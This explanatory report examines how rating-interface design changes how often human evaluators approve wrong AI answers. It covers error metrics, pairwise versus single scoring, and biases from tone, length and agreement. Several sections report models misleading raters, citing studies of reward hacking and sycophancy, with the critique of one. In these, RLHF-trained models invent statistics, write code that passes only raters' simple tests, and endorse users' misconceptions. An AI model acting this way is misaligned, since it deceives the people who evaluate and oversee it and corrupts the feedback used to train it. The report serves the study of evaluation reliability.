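# How the design of rating interfaces changes how often evaluators are fooled

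## What does it mean for a rater to be fooled, and how is it measured?

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots ask people, called raters (or evaluators, labelers or annotators), to judge the systems' answers. They use these judgments to train new models and rank finished ones. The rating interface consists of the answer, any aids such as citations or an automatic fact-check, the response form, and the time allowed. A rater is fooled when they approve a wrong answer. Researchers study whether changing the interface makes this happen less often, and how many correct answers raters reject as a result.

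### One rating from start to finish

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 raters a reading task. Each rater saw a long passage, a question about it, two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and would take about 15 minutes to read, but raters had only three minutes, so they had to search the text for the relevant parts. They then chose one of five buttons, ranging from full confidence in option A through "I'm not sure" to full confidence in option B, and typed a reason. A right verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. To screen out careless raters, Wen and colleagues had first hired 45 people, watched each judge ten practice arguments, and dropped those who did badly, especially those who simply agreed with the model.

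One question was whether redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read, would improve the publications or bring publishers more money. The correct answer was that it would improve the publications, but the model chose the other option. It supported this choice with what looked like quotations from the passage, full of figures on what open access would add to the British, American and Australian economies. The rater approved and wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Wen and colleagues report that the model had fabricated the statistics. Even real figures about national economies would have shown little about publishers' income.

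The gold label is the verdict that a study treats as the truth. For Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, it came from three to five people who had answered the same question with no time limit. Their raters also judged computer programs, and there the gold label came from running each program against an average of 34 tests. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters checked single factual sentences, and the gold label was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

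Gold labels also contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic answer-checkers, report wrong references for 11% of the solutions in one coding benchmark and errors in about 20% of the labels in a dataset of graded mathematical reasoning. If a gold label marks a good answer as bad, a rater who correctly approves that answer counts as fooled. This tends to inflate the measured rate under every interface alike, so the difference between two interfaces in the same study is usually more reliable than either rate alone.

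### Where the ratings go

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes the usual steps. A developer starts with a model that can already follow requests, collects human preferences, and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The reward model is used instead of human raters in this last step because people could never supply enough judgments.

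The ratings can be scalar (one answer, one score on a fixed scale), but pairwise comparison is more common: the rater sees two answers and picks the better. To turn picks into scores, developers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, with $r$ the reward model's score,

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

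Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include correctness. If raters prefer the answer with the invented statistics, its score goes up, the correct answer's score goes down, and the language model learns to write more like the preferred answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the same warning: "A labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong." The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists "the interface they used" among the things about raters that end up in the single reward score. In tests with people, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing.

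Outsiders can rarely check how often raters are fooled in practice. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a summary of the training data for Anthropic's model of that name, lists preference data among the sources. But according to the RLHF Book, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data, so outsiders can't count the wrong answers that raters preferred.

Ratings also decide public rankings. On the website Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer before learning which models they were. They had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn these votes into a ranking. In July 2026 the company added an automatic fact check. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) attributes this to a worry that people will choose a response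 full of errors for its formatting, length or tone. After checking over 2 million claims, Arena found only a weak positive relation between how well people liked a model and how accurate its claims were. This result compares whole models and doesn't show how many voters were fooled. Some of the gap between popularity and accuracy has other causes, since a model that declines to answer makes no false claims but still deserves to lose the vote.

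### The error rates

For such a count, take a batch of answers with gold labels. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of the correct answers that raters approve, and $f$ the share of the wrong answers that raters approve. Then

$$\text{false positive rate} = f = \frac{\text{wrong answers approved}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

$$\text{false rejection rate} = 1 - t = \frac{\text{correct answers rejected}}{\text{all correct answers}}$$

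$$\text{accuracy} = pt + (1-p)(1-f)$$

The false positive rate is the most direct measure of being fooled. Somebody who has to use the approved answers may care more about a different number, the share of approvals that are wrong. Out of $N$ answers, $(1-p)N$ are wrong and raters approve $(1-p)fN$ of them. They also approve $ptN$ correct ones. Dividing the wrong approvals by all approvals, $N$ drops out:

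$$\text{share of approved answers that are wrong} = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pt}$$

In pairwise comparison, the error rate is the share of pairs with one correct and one wrong answer in which the rater prefers the wrong one. Guessing produces an error rate of 50% on average. Each error both favors a wrong answer and rejects a correct one, so the rate cannot distinguish gullible raters from harsh ones.

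The separation matters a good deal when raters judge single answers. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct and 40 are wrong, and a team replaces its rating interface with a stricter one.

| | Original interface | Stricter interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved (of 60) | 54 | 42 |
| Wrong answers approved (of 40) | 18 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 25% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 30% |
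| Share of approvals that are wrong | 25% | 19% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 72% |

An interface can reduce how often raters are fooled into approving wrong answers without making them more accurate. On the stricter interface, raters approve far fewer wrong answers, but they are less accurate overall because they avoid 8 wrong approvals and reject 12 more correct answers.

The fall in accuracy also depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. If the mix were reversed, to 40 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, the same raters with the same error rates would become more accurate with the stricter interface, rising from 69% to 73%. The share of approvals that are wrong would be much higher than before on both interfaces, at 43% and 35%, because raters would see more wrong answers, not because they had become easier to fool.

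Have the raters on the stricter screen become any better at telling right from wrong? One test is Youden's index, $J = t - f$, which Gupta and Joshi use for automatic checkers. It is 0.45 on both screens. Another comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people picking out faint signals from noise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. Let $H$ be the share of wrong answers that the rater rejects and $FA$ the share of correct answers that the rater rejects. Sensitivity is

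$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the example $d'$ slips from 1.41 to 1.20. On neither measure have the raters become more discerning. They have become more suspicious, which in the theory is a shift of criterion, meaning the amount of evidence somebody wants before calling an answer wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human monitoring of AI in similar terms, as a search for cues that goes on until the evidence warrants stepping in. An interface could work on either part of that, by making the cues easier to find or by making the rater quicker to object. A study that counts only the errors raters catch would credit both equally. It would also give full marks to a rater who rejects everything.

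Suspicion may still be worthwhile. In the first mix, the stricter screen is better if a wrong approval does more than one and a half times the damage of a false rejection (12 divided by 8). There is some evidence that wrong approvals (false positives) are worse for training, though it comes from automatic checkers, not people. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model learned to write code from a checker that made random errors, with $J$ held at 0.3. The model ended at a score of 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong approvals, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more harm. When a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", a model's success rate on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A human weakness for invented statistics seems closer to this kind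 of error than to random error, and a false positive rate alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

Studies also define being fooled differently, which changes the rates they report. Wen and colleagues counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection, which lowers the false positive rate when raters are unsure about a wrong answer. Jain and colleagues counted "Can't confidently assess" as a mistake regardless of the sentence, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

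### When the screen includes an AI aid

Many of the interfaces researchers have tried add an AI aid, such as a second model that checks the answer. The rater then sees two AI outputs, either of which may be wrong. Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. Under-reliance means ignoring the aid when it is right.

Researchers also disagree on how to count over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted over-reliance whenever a person's final decision followed wrong advice. Another ten asked for a decision before showing the advice, then measured how often people kept a correct decision despite wrong advice and how often they gave up a wrong one for correct advice. The first method includes mistakes that people would have made without the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids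 this by counting only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. Jain and colleagues compared raters with and without the aid on the sentences that the aid got wrong.

Over-reliance on an aid also differs from being fooled by an answer. If a rater agrees with an AI checker that wrongly marks a true sentence as inaccurate, the rater has over-relied on the checker, but the result is a false rejection. Over-reliance produces a false positive only when the checker passes a false sentence. Jain and colleagues split their results by whether the checker was right, not by whether the sentence was true, so they give no false positive rate.

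### Why accuracy, agreement and trust may not settle it

Many studies don't report a false positive rate and often report accuracy instead, as did 16 of the 22 in the review by Raees and Papangelis. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often raters are fooled. In the 100-answer example, raters who approve 46 correct answers and 10 wrong ones score 76%, the same as on the original interface, but their false positive rate drops from 45% to 25%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies don't measure over- or under-reliance and only test whether a person with AI help beats a person without it.

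Agreement between raters is an even weaker guide, because raters who miss the same errors will agree with each other. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the gold labels. The raters mostly tested programs on a couple of simple cases, so they would all miss the fault in a program that handles simple cases but fails on others. Some studies report how often people agree with the AI, or how often they switch to its answer. These figures can show how often people are fooled only if the cases where the AI was right are separated from those where it was wrong.

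Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. A rater can reasonably trust a model that is nearly always right and still approve all its mistakes, or distrust a model and follow it anyway because they lack time to check. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust scores do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI when they should. If raters report less trust with a new interface, they may be catching more errors, or they may only be warier of everything on the screen.

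## What makes a wrong answer convincing, and does training on ratings make it worse?

Raters can see an answer's tone, length and polish at a glance, but checking its facts takes work. Distractor features can therefore sway their ratings. These are traits, such as an assertive tone, that are irrelevant to the criterion the rater should be judging. Training on the ratings can then make these traits more common in both right and wrong answers.

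### Tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in several styles. Hidden instructions set the style, such as authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers then marked the answers they thought contained factual errors. To get gold labels, the researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves, about 60 per style.

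| Style of answer | Raters marked a factual error in | Researchers marked one in | Share of errors that raters missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the 300 answers are typical of the rest. Its values are minimums because they also assume that raters never marked a sound answer as wrong. Raters noticed the fewest errors in assertive answers, which contained the most. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but few probably did so at length. At £0.60 per pair, they earned a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

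The direction of this result is more reliable than the exact sizes. The researchers knew what they were testing, and the rate for cautious answers is based on fewer than ten wrong answers. Besides differing in tone, cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Models given the cautious instruction also refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without it, and the table excludes refusals.

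Complex language mattered less. Raters marked errors in 4.4% of the answers written in complex language, while the researchers found errors in 18.6%. For answers in simple language, the figures were 5.1% and 25.0%. Fluency no longer helps much in telling good answers from bad ones, since only about 1% of the answers in an earlier round of the study had grammar or spelling errors.

In that earlier round, Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group of raters for one overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters' general impression of an answer also seemed to affect how they judged its details. When the researchers paired an answer with a request it wasn't written for, raters more often marked it as factually wrong, though its facts hadn't changed.

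Tone is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, because models usually don't sound unsure when they are likely to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers carried no hedge, and 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong. Hedges can help when they are attached to wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers hedged exactly those turns where an AI partner was wrong, and acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns did not fall significantly.

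### Length and the number of claims

Raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues gave longer answers higher scores, until the answers became repetitive. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence from other work that longer responses are over-represented among those people prefer, and that reward models learn to use length as a proxy for quality.

The bias toward longer answers can also reverse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test in which reward models chose between correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. An older model chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was wordy, but only 49.5% of the time, about chance, when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them chose it 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was wordy. Developers may have overcorrected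 for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a reward model for a single bias redirects training pressure toward the others.

How convincing an answer is may depend less on its length than on how many claims it contains. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people chat with an AI or a human persuader about a British policy, for a median of 14 minutes, and measured how much their agreement with the policy shifted. AI shifted people's views more than crowdworkers, professional canvassers or champion debaters did. Its lead over debaters who had practiced against it was 4.1 percentage points. That lead disappeared when AI had to keep its messages as short as the debaters' and write them as slowly, which also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

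Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Assertive wording misled raters in the 2023 experiment, but it didn't explain why AI was more persuasive here, since AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders. People also barely noticed falsehoods. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

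These figures can't be used as a false positive rate, because they describe opinions on policy, which have no gold label, and the participants weren't asked to check anything. Still, a rater with a fixed time limit has less time for each claim when an answer is dense, so an answer could gain approval by including more claims than the rater has time to check.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) comes closer to rating, because its participants answered quiz questions with known answers. Without a persuader, they got about 70% right. Human persuaders who argued for wrong answers lowered this by 7.8 points, to 62.4%, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered it further. But Claude also raised scores more than the humans did when the persuaders argued for correct answers. An interface that only made raters harder to persuade would therefore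 probably also make them reject more correct answers.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions, from "climate change is a hoax" to "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". For each one, a model wrote one reply that corrected the belief and explained why, and another that endorsed it. Five crowdworkers compared each pair and were told not to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

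In this study, the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred the endorsement to a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of misconceptions. It still preferred the endorsement to an explained correction for 45% of the hardest ones. Both figures describe the reward model's preferences and are easy to mistake for human error rates.

The human test is better evidence about skilled deception than about flattery. The endorsements couldn't flatter the raters, who didn't hold the beliefs being endorsed. The model that wrote the endorsements was instructed to deceive, and the researchers kept the draft that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096. Ordinary wrong answers are probably less convincing. Some of the gold labels are also questionable. The hardest group includes the claim that "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which is far from clearly false,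 but a rater who preferred the endorsement of it would count as fooled.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at ratings that developers had used. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data, had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

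Agreeing with users isn't always a fault, however, since they are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The gap is the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable response was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable one was.

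| Preference data | Who judged | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (now Arena) | Visitors, judging replies to their own questions | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, choosing among four responses | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

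The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. The results for invalid claims are more worrying, at least for Arena, whose visitors judge the answers they receive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues plausibly suggest that the rating procedure may explain part of the difference between datasets. A distractor feature may also affect pairwise and scalar ratings to different degrees. But the three datasets also differ in their raters, questions and models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the interface.

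Replacing human evaluators with language models may make ratings favor sycophantic responses more. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language models acting as judges favored these responses about 75–85% of the time, while people favored them about 50% of the time, the rate expected if they had no preference.

### What raters approved before and after training

A weakness in raters becomes a larger problem if training exploits it. For sycophancy, the evidence that this happens is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased as Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that training began. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of several responses, two forms decreased. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and points out that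 it doesn't separate the reward's effect from the training algorithm's.

Wen and colleagues tested this more directly by showing people answers from a model before and after RLHF. The three-minute reading task used questions from the QuALITY dataset, and a second task used programming problems from the APPS collection. For the programming task, ten students, mainly of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. They answered on the same kind of five-step confidence scale as the raters in the reading task. Pay ranged from $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence to $1 for a wrong verdict with full confidence.

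The researchers tried three sources of reward. The reading task used two reward models, a task-specific one trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions and a general one trained on votes from Arena. In programming, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, to imitate the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. Raters then judged answers to 250 questions in each setting without knowing which version of the model had written each answer.

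| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise in percentage points | 24.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |
| All wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

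Wen and colleagues' abstract gives the rises in the false positive rate as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points, and both rates grew by about 60% in relative terms. Approval rose although the models had barely become more accurate. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The false positive rates cover only items that both versions got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise. A few gullible raters can't explain it either, because between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF. With ten raters, the programming result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Raters didn't reduce their effort, either. In the reading task they used their full three minutes for both versions, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained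 model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

The programs show how a model can get past a particular way of checking. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the rater's first test, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program. The trained model's program was also harder to read, with nested loops and no separate functions, so the rater had to rely on those tests. In the reading task, wrong arguments became more consistent and their invented evidence more relevant.

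In a further comparison, Wen and colleagues used correctness itself as the reward, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the increase, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and reran part of the training. They found that the reward model in the reading task received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. It could therefore score how plausible the argument sounded but couldn't check it against the story. Wen and colleagues' own list of training inputs doesn't include the story either.

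The training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, and it judged the text insufficient in 86–89% of cases. Without enough text, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can raise its reward only by arguing better for a guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the resulting model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. In the programming task, the training code also truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

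Chandna and colleagues then fixed the reading setup that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Reward hacking, meaning a rising reward with falling correctness, disappeared, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't by itself explain the reward hacking, which also depended on the older model or on the prompts.

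They did not rerun the human study or retrain either the task-specific version or the programming one. They said they would be somewhat surprised if the truncation explained most of the effect for programming.

The original researchers said in a reply published with the critique that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They withheld the story to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text, and they said truncation is common in popular training software. They still regarded the deception as unintended because they had neither prompted nor rewarded the model for it, but they accepted that "intentionality is a spectrum". Their reply is fair about intent but weaker on realism, because a rater with three minutes can search the passage for a quotation. The reward model had no passage to search, so the model could invent a quotation without being penalized.

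This dispute does not invalidate the human measurements. With the same screen, time limit and pay, raters approved far more of the wrong answers from the trained models than from the earlier ones. But the critique does undermine generalizing from this result to ordinary RLHF. The figure of 24 percentage points should not be taken as the usual effect of training on ratings, especially where the reward model has access to the evidence and the model being trained has enough information to learn the right answer. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

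Other evidence supports that milder claim. In *RLHS* (2025), people in a simulated marketplace rated their satisfaction with an RLHF-trained model at 3.74 on average immediately after its advice, and at 2.65 once they learned how things had turned out. The immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how much the advice had benefited them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised satisfaction scores and, in a marketplace test, also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

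### Why an interface has no fixed error rate

Wen and colleagues' raters used one interface and had two very different false positive rates, because the wrong answers had changed. A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose raters approve 20% of plain wrong answers and 70% of persuasive ones. If $s$ is the share of wrong answers that are persuasive, the false positive rate is

$$f = (1-s) \times 20\% + s \times 70\%$$

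If 80% of answers are plain and 20% are persuasive, $f$ is 16% + 14% = 30%. If the proportions are reversed, $f$ doubles to 4% + 56% = 60%, even though the screen and each rater's chance of catching either kind of error stay the same.

Training on ratings can cause such a shift even if the model learns no new way to mislead raters. Of every 100 wrong answers in the first mix, 80 are plain and 20 are persuasive. Raters approve 16 of the plain ones and 14 of the persuasive ones, so persuasive answers make up 47% of the approved errors. If the next model's errors have the same mix as the approved ones, the false positive rate rises to 43%, and after another round to 58%. Real training is messier than this, but approval favors the errors that raters are worst at catching.

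The same arithmetic affects comparisons between interfaces. Suppose one interface helps evaluators catch more plain errors but not persuasive ones, while another reduces their approval of both kinds by a quarter.

| Interface | Approval of plain / persuasive errors | False positive rate, 20% persuasive | False positive rate, 80% persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% / 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Better on plain errors only | 5% / 70% | 18% | 57% |
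| A quarter lower on both | 15% / 52.5% | 22.5% | 45% |

On today's mix, the interface that helps only with plain errors has the lowest false positive rate, at 18%. On the later mix it loses nearly all its advantage, and the other interface is clearly better. A team that introduced the other interface while the mix shifted would see its false positive rate rise from 30% to 45%. It might conclude that the new interface had failed, even though the rate would have reached 60% without it. To avoid this mistake, a team has to test both interfaces on the same answers and report results separately for plain and persuasive errors.

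A higher false positive rate can also coincide with fewer wrong approvals, if training makes the model right more often. If 40 of 100 answers are wrong and raters approve 30% of those, they approve 12 wrong answers. If training reduces the wrong answers to 10 and raters approve 60% of them, they approve only 6, though the remaining errors are harder to catch.

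## Are raters fooled less when they compare two answers or when they score one?

A direct test of this question is hard to find and may not exist. It would have one group of raters compare AI answers in pairs and another group score the same answers one at a time, then check both groups against gold labels. The closest studies with people suggest that comparison is faster and more consistent, and sometimes more accurate. Tests with AI judges suggest that comparison does worse when the wrong answer is more polished.

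### What a second answer changes

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built pairs of long answers to the same question and planted false facts in one answer of each pair. In a pair about the design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the tower has nine stories in one answer and eight in the other. A rater who sees only the first answer has no particular reason to doubt the nine. A rater who sees both knows that at least one number is wrong, and also knows what to look up. (The tower has eight.)

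This only works if the second answer covers the same point without repeating the mistake. Two answers from the same model may well share an error, and their agreement could reassure the rater. A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong, so a rater who has no time to look up the tower still has to guess, and may go by tone.

Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which they see one at a time. Christopher Hsee's evaluability hypothesis, from the 1990s, holds that some qualities are hard to judge without a point of comparison and therefore count for more in joint evaluation. In his best-known example, people priced secondhand music dictionaries. People who saw only one offered more for a dictionary in perfect condition with 10,000 entries than for one with a torn cover and 20,000 entries. They could easily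 see whether the cover was torn, but few would have known whether 10,000 entries was a lot. People who saw both dictionaries offered more for the larger one.

Like the number of entries, the number of stories in a tower means little to most raters until they see a different number. Slight variations in style are also hard to judge in a single answer. A fairly confident answer reads as normal by itself, but next to a cautious one it can seem to come from someone who knows more. The hypothesis therefore predicts that comparison makes raters notice both contradictions and differences in style. Raters would be most likely to be fooled when a confident wrong answer appears beside a hesitant correct one and they can't check the point on which the two differ.

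Comparison also removes the effect of differences in how strict raters are. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) explains that this happens because the items serve as reference points for each other. It gives the example of three photographs showing a clear smile, a clear non-smile and a borderline expression. Raters will disagree about whether to label the third a smile, but they can easily place it between the other two.

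In signal detection theory, the threshold is the criterion, and its absence makes the error rates of the two formats hard to compare. Suppose a rater forms an impression of each answer separately and picks the one that seems better. The standard model then gives

$$P(\text{rater picks the correct answer}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. In the earlier 100-answer example, raters on the original interface had a $d'$ of 1.41, which gives 84%. The same raters, with no change in their ability to tell right from wrong, would thus have a false positive rate of 45% when judging single answers and a pairwise error rate of 16% when comparing. A team that changed formats and saw its error rate drop from 45% to 16% would have learned nothing about which format is better. A fairer test is to have one group score answers separately, count how often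 the correct answer gets the higher score, and set that against the choices of people who compared the answers directly.

### Experiments with people

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports a test of comparing against scoring, though not with AI answers. For each of seven tasks, the researchers recruited 100 crowdworkers and randomly assigned them either to compare items or to give each item a number. They converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two items had the higher number, and counted a tie as half an error. Five of the tasks had known answers.

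| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when giving numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |

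Comparing took 40–56% less time and led to fewer errors in all five tasks. But accuracy improved most for circles, which people can compare at a glance, and hardly at all for spelling. The spelling task is the most like rating an AI answer, because people had to search a text for mistakes. They did badly in both formats, given that guessing would be wrong half the time. Comparing two different paragraphs may also have helped less than comparing two answers to the same question would, because one paragraph gives no clue to where the other's mistakes are.

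The formats also seem to differ more when a task is a matter of taste. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), a later reanalysis of this kind of crowd data, found the clearest difference for guessing ages, judging search results and rating advertising taglines.

Professional translators did a task closer to that of a rater looking for errors in a study by Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. They marked each error in machine translations and recorded its type and severity. Eight judged translations from Chinese to English, and ten judged translations from English to German. They saw either one translation at a time or two translations of the same text side by side, and the same three people judged each translation in both formats.

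| | Chinese to English, one at a time | Chinese to English, side by side | English to German, one at a time | English to German, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between translators on which translation was better (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Consistency in marking an error that two translations share | 27% | 68% | 45% | 79% |

When the translators compared translations side by side, agreement rose only modestly, but they became far more consistent. When they saw one translation at a time, they often marked a mistake in one and let the same mistake pass in another. Consistency also improved between translations that never appeared together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese to English and from 46% to 64% for English to German. Seeing pairs may have made the translators more alert in general. They may also have improved with practice, since they did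 the single-translation work in 2023 and the side-by-side work in 2024.

When translators saw translations side by side, they also marked more major accuracy errors in the Chinese-to-English texts. Some of the increase came from translators relabeling terminology or style problems as accuracy problems. But Song and colleagues also reviewed 50 passages from the translation system with the largest increase, and found many accuracy errors that translators had not marked when they saw its translations alone. There was no similar increase in the English-to-German texts. The study had no gold labels, so some of the additional marks could be false alarms. It is reasonable evidence that comparison leads people to notice more, but weaker evidence that it makes them better at distinguishing real errors from correct translations.

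In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) studied a task closer to fact-checking, in which crowdworkers judged whether summaries of news articles matched the articles. The crowdworkers either scored each summary from 1 to 5 or picked the most and least accurate of four. The researchers then split the raters into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the four summarizing models in the same order. On a dataset where most summaries were good, raters using the scoring format gave many 4s and 5s, and the correlation between the halves was only 0.46, compared with 0.88 for the picking format. On a dataset where quality varied more, both formats reached at least 0.90.

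Scoring therefore seems to have failed mainly because raters used only the top of the scale. Extending the scale to ten points raised the correlation on the first dataset slightly, to 0.51. Individual scores were also unstable. When 43 workers repeated their ratings a week later, their scores on the five-point scale changed by an average of 0.92 points.

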